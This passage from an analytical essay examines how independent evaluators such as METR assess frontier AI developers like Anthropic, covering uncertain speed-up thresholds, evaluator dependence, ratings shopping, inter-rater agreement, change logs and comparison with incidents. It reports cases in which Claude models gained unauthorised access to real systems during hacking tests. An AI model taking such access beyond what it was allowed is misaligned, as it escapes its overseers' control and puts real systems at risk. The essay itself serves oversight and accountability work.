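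Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

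METR was right about the wording, because when the uncertainty runs from about 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning, even though it determines which side of the threshold the estimate is on. Evaluators and developers should publish the estimate with its range, and give the probability that the threshold has been crossed instead of a yes or no.

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed it.

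In an earlier case, METR and Anthropic disagreed only about the evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's argument inadequate. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of the model automating a whole field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. An entry with separate fields for the judgement and the developer's argument could record both of METR's views without seeming contradictory.

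METR published two versions of that review, one covering the report as METR first received it and the other covering changes Anthropic planned to make in response. METR recommends reading the original, which seems right, because a reader who sees only the corrected report and a mild review of it can't tell how good the developer's first attempt was.

### Dependence on access and money

METR discloses that its need for good relations with companies affected the four-company pilot. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards in future.

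Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing, but an evaluator may be quicker to judge a claim weak when publishing it would annoy a company it needs. It has more to lose by annoying A, which gives it deep access, than C, which gives it none, so it may publish unflattering claims about C more readily.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

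METR's published work is some evidence against the stronger version of this charge. METR contradicted Anthropic on the threshold and criticised the February report in detail, including a survey summary in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But readers can't see any criticism that METR decided not to make. Gyges's point about revocable access is the hardest to answer, because it would apply even to an honest evaluator.

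Payment creates a similar dependence. METR accepts no payment from developers, but many of the auditors that developers are now hiring will presumably charge fees. A firm that earns a large part of its income from developer B has a reason to keep B happy, so its entry on B should state the fee and the share of the firm's revenue it represents.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would reduce these pressures. The developer would see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material, so a developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues also want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer to publish which recommendations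 it will adopt. Agreeing on these terms beforehand matters most, because an evaluator has much less bargaining power once it has found something embarrassing.

### Choosing among evaluators

A developer that can't influence its evaluator may still be able to choose a different one. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp analysed this problem for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, a bond issuer can see ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favourable. Every agency is honest and right on average, but the published ratings are too high if investors don't allow for the ratings they never see.

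The size of the error depends on how much the agencies disagree. Suppose B's safeguards deserve a score of 60 out of 100, and each auditor's estimate is normally distributed around 60 with standard deviation s. If B commissions n independent audits and publishes the best, the average published score is

60 + e_n × s,

where e_n is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two draws and 1.16 for five. When the auditors nearly agree (s = 2), choosing the better of two audits adds only about one point. When they disagree widely (s = 10), it adds 5.6 points, and choosing the best of five adds 11.6. If A has the same safeguards and commissions a single audit, B will on average look better by that amount.

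Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that complex assets encourage shopping for ratings, because ratings of them differ more, and that more competition between rating agencies makes the problem worse. The first conclusion carries over easily to AI, because frontier models are among the most complex things anyone has tried to rate. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

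The analogy is weaker in other ways. Few organisations can yet assess a frontier developer, so there is less choice than in the model. Having several evaluators isn't a sign of shopping either, since they may cover different risks or check each other. Anthropic already works with several evaluators and has been in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It has also said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. A developer that lets every evaluator publish can't pick the best result afterwards, but it could still pick lenient evaluators at the start, which the model doesn't cover.

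A company can shop for results in the way the model describes only if it can suppress a result. Anthropic had that power over the October review, and all four companies had a form of it in the pilot. Nothing suggests that any of them used it to hide a bad result, but nobody outside could tell if they had. A public register would help by listing each assessment before it begins and noting any that end without a report. Readers who know that B commissioned five audits and published one can at least ask about the other four.

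### A second team with the same file

An independent evaluator can be wrong. A second team can check its judgements by grading each developer from the same complete file, without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the two teams put B in different bands, B's grade depends on who did the grading. The second team may also find simple errors, like the missing survey answer that Anthropic had miscounted.

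Agreement can look more impressive than it is. Suppose both teams rate seven of every ten developers "low" and the rest "moderate". If they assigned the grades at random in those proportions, they would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on seven of nine developers, or 78%, a standard correction for chance called Cohen's kappa gives

(0.78 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.47,

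so they have achieved a little less than half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. With only nine developers, even that figure is very rough.

The second team can't find a fact that nobody put in the file. If B withheld a page, both teams will judge B without it and may agree completely. The second team also has to see the same redacted evidence as the first, and it has to be independent of the subject. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. That review may well have caught mistakes, but it isn't independent, because the assessment is about Claude models.

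### Repeating the assessment and logging changes

Repeating an assessment in the next window with exactly the same tasks, prompts and budgets shows whether a developer has changed. It can't reveal a flaw in the method, because the flaw will affect both rounds alike. Kinniment and colleagues found that the most relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so an evaluator also can't keep one method for long. A test that every model already passes can't show further improvement.

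When the evaluator has to change the test, it should also run the new version on an old model. Suppose developer A's model scored 62 in March, and its new model scores 70 in September on a revised test. If the March model scores 67 on the revised test, five points of the eight-point increase come from the test and three from the model. This requires access to the March model in September, which the evaluator should arrange with A in advance.

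A change in the data can have the same effect as a change in the test. Mowshowitz notes that one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included more of the company's recent internal models. Readers who saw only the two figures could easily think progress had sped up again between the two estimates.

The evaluator should keep a public log with the date of each change, the reason for it, its effect on every developer's result, and whether the evaluator made it before seeing the new results. Anthropic's August report has a section like this, which lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Without such a list, readers would assume that a "low" in August meant the same as a "low" in February.

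A log should also distinguish a change in risk from a change in knowledge. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic made the second revision after discovering an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The gap already existed when Anthropic published the earlier rating, so that rating was wrong at the time.

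Logs don't record changes that nobody notices, such as assessors gradually becoming stricter. To catch this, the evaluator can slip an old file, with the names removed, into each new round. If this year's assessors grade last year's file a band higher, stricter grading probably explains some of this year's other increases too.

### Comparing judgements with later incidents

Incidents are the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the evidence, but they can take a long time to come to light. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR.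 They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anyone who had checked a February assessment against the incidents known in July would have missed the one from January, because it was not yet public. Evaluators should repeat this check for at least a year or two after publication, and count incidents both by when they happened and by when they came to light.

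They should also look for common causes. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each one a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Counting them as four separate failures would overstate what they show about Anthropic, and part of the fault lay in the testing environment.

One incident rarely proves a grade wrong, since an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. It can be better evidence about how developers rank against each other. Suppose the evaluator gave developer A a 5% chance of a certain kind of break-in and developer B a 20% chance, and then only B has one. The chance of that outcome was 19% if the evaluator was right (0.95 × 0.20) and 4% if the two estimates should have been swapped (0.80 × 0.05). The incident therefore favours the published ranking over the reverse by nearly five to one, provided a break-in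 at A would have been just as likely to become known.

The evaluator gave C no risk level, so no incident can prove C's entry wrong. An evaluator could protect its record by declining to judge difficult cases, so it should publish both how often it declines and how often its judgements turn out to be right.
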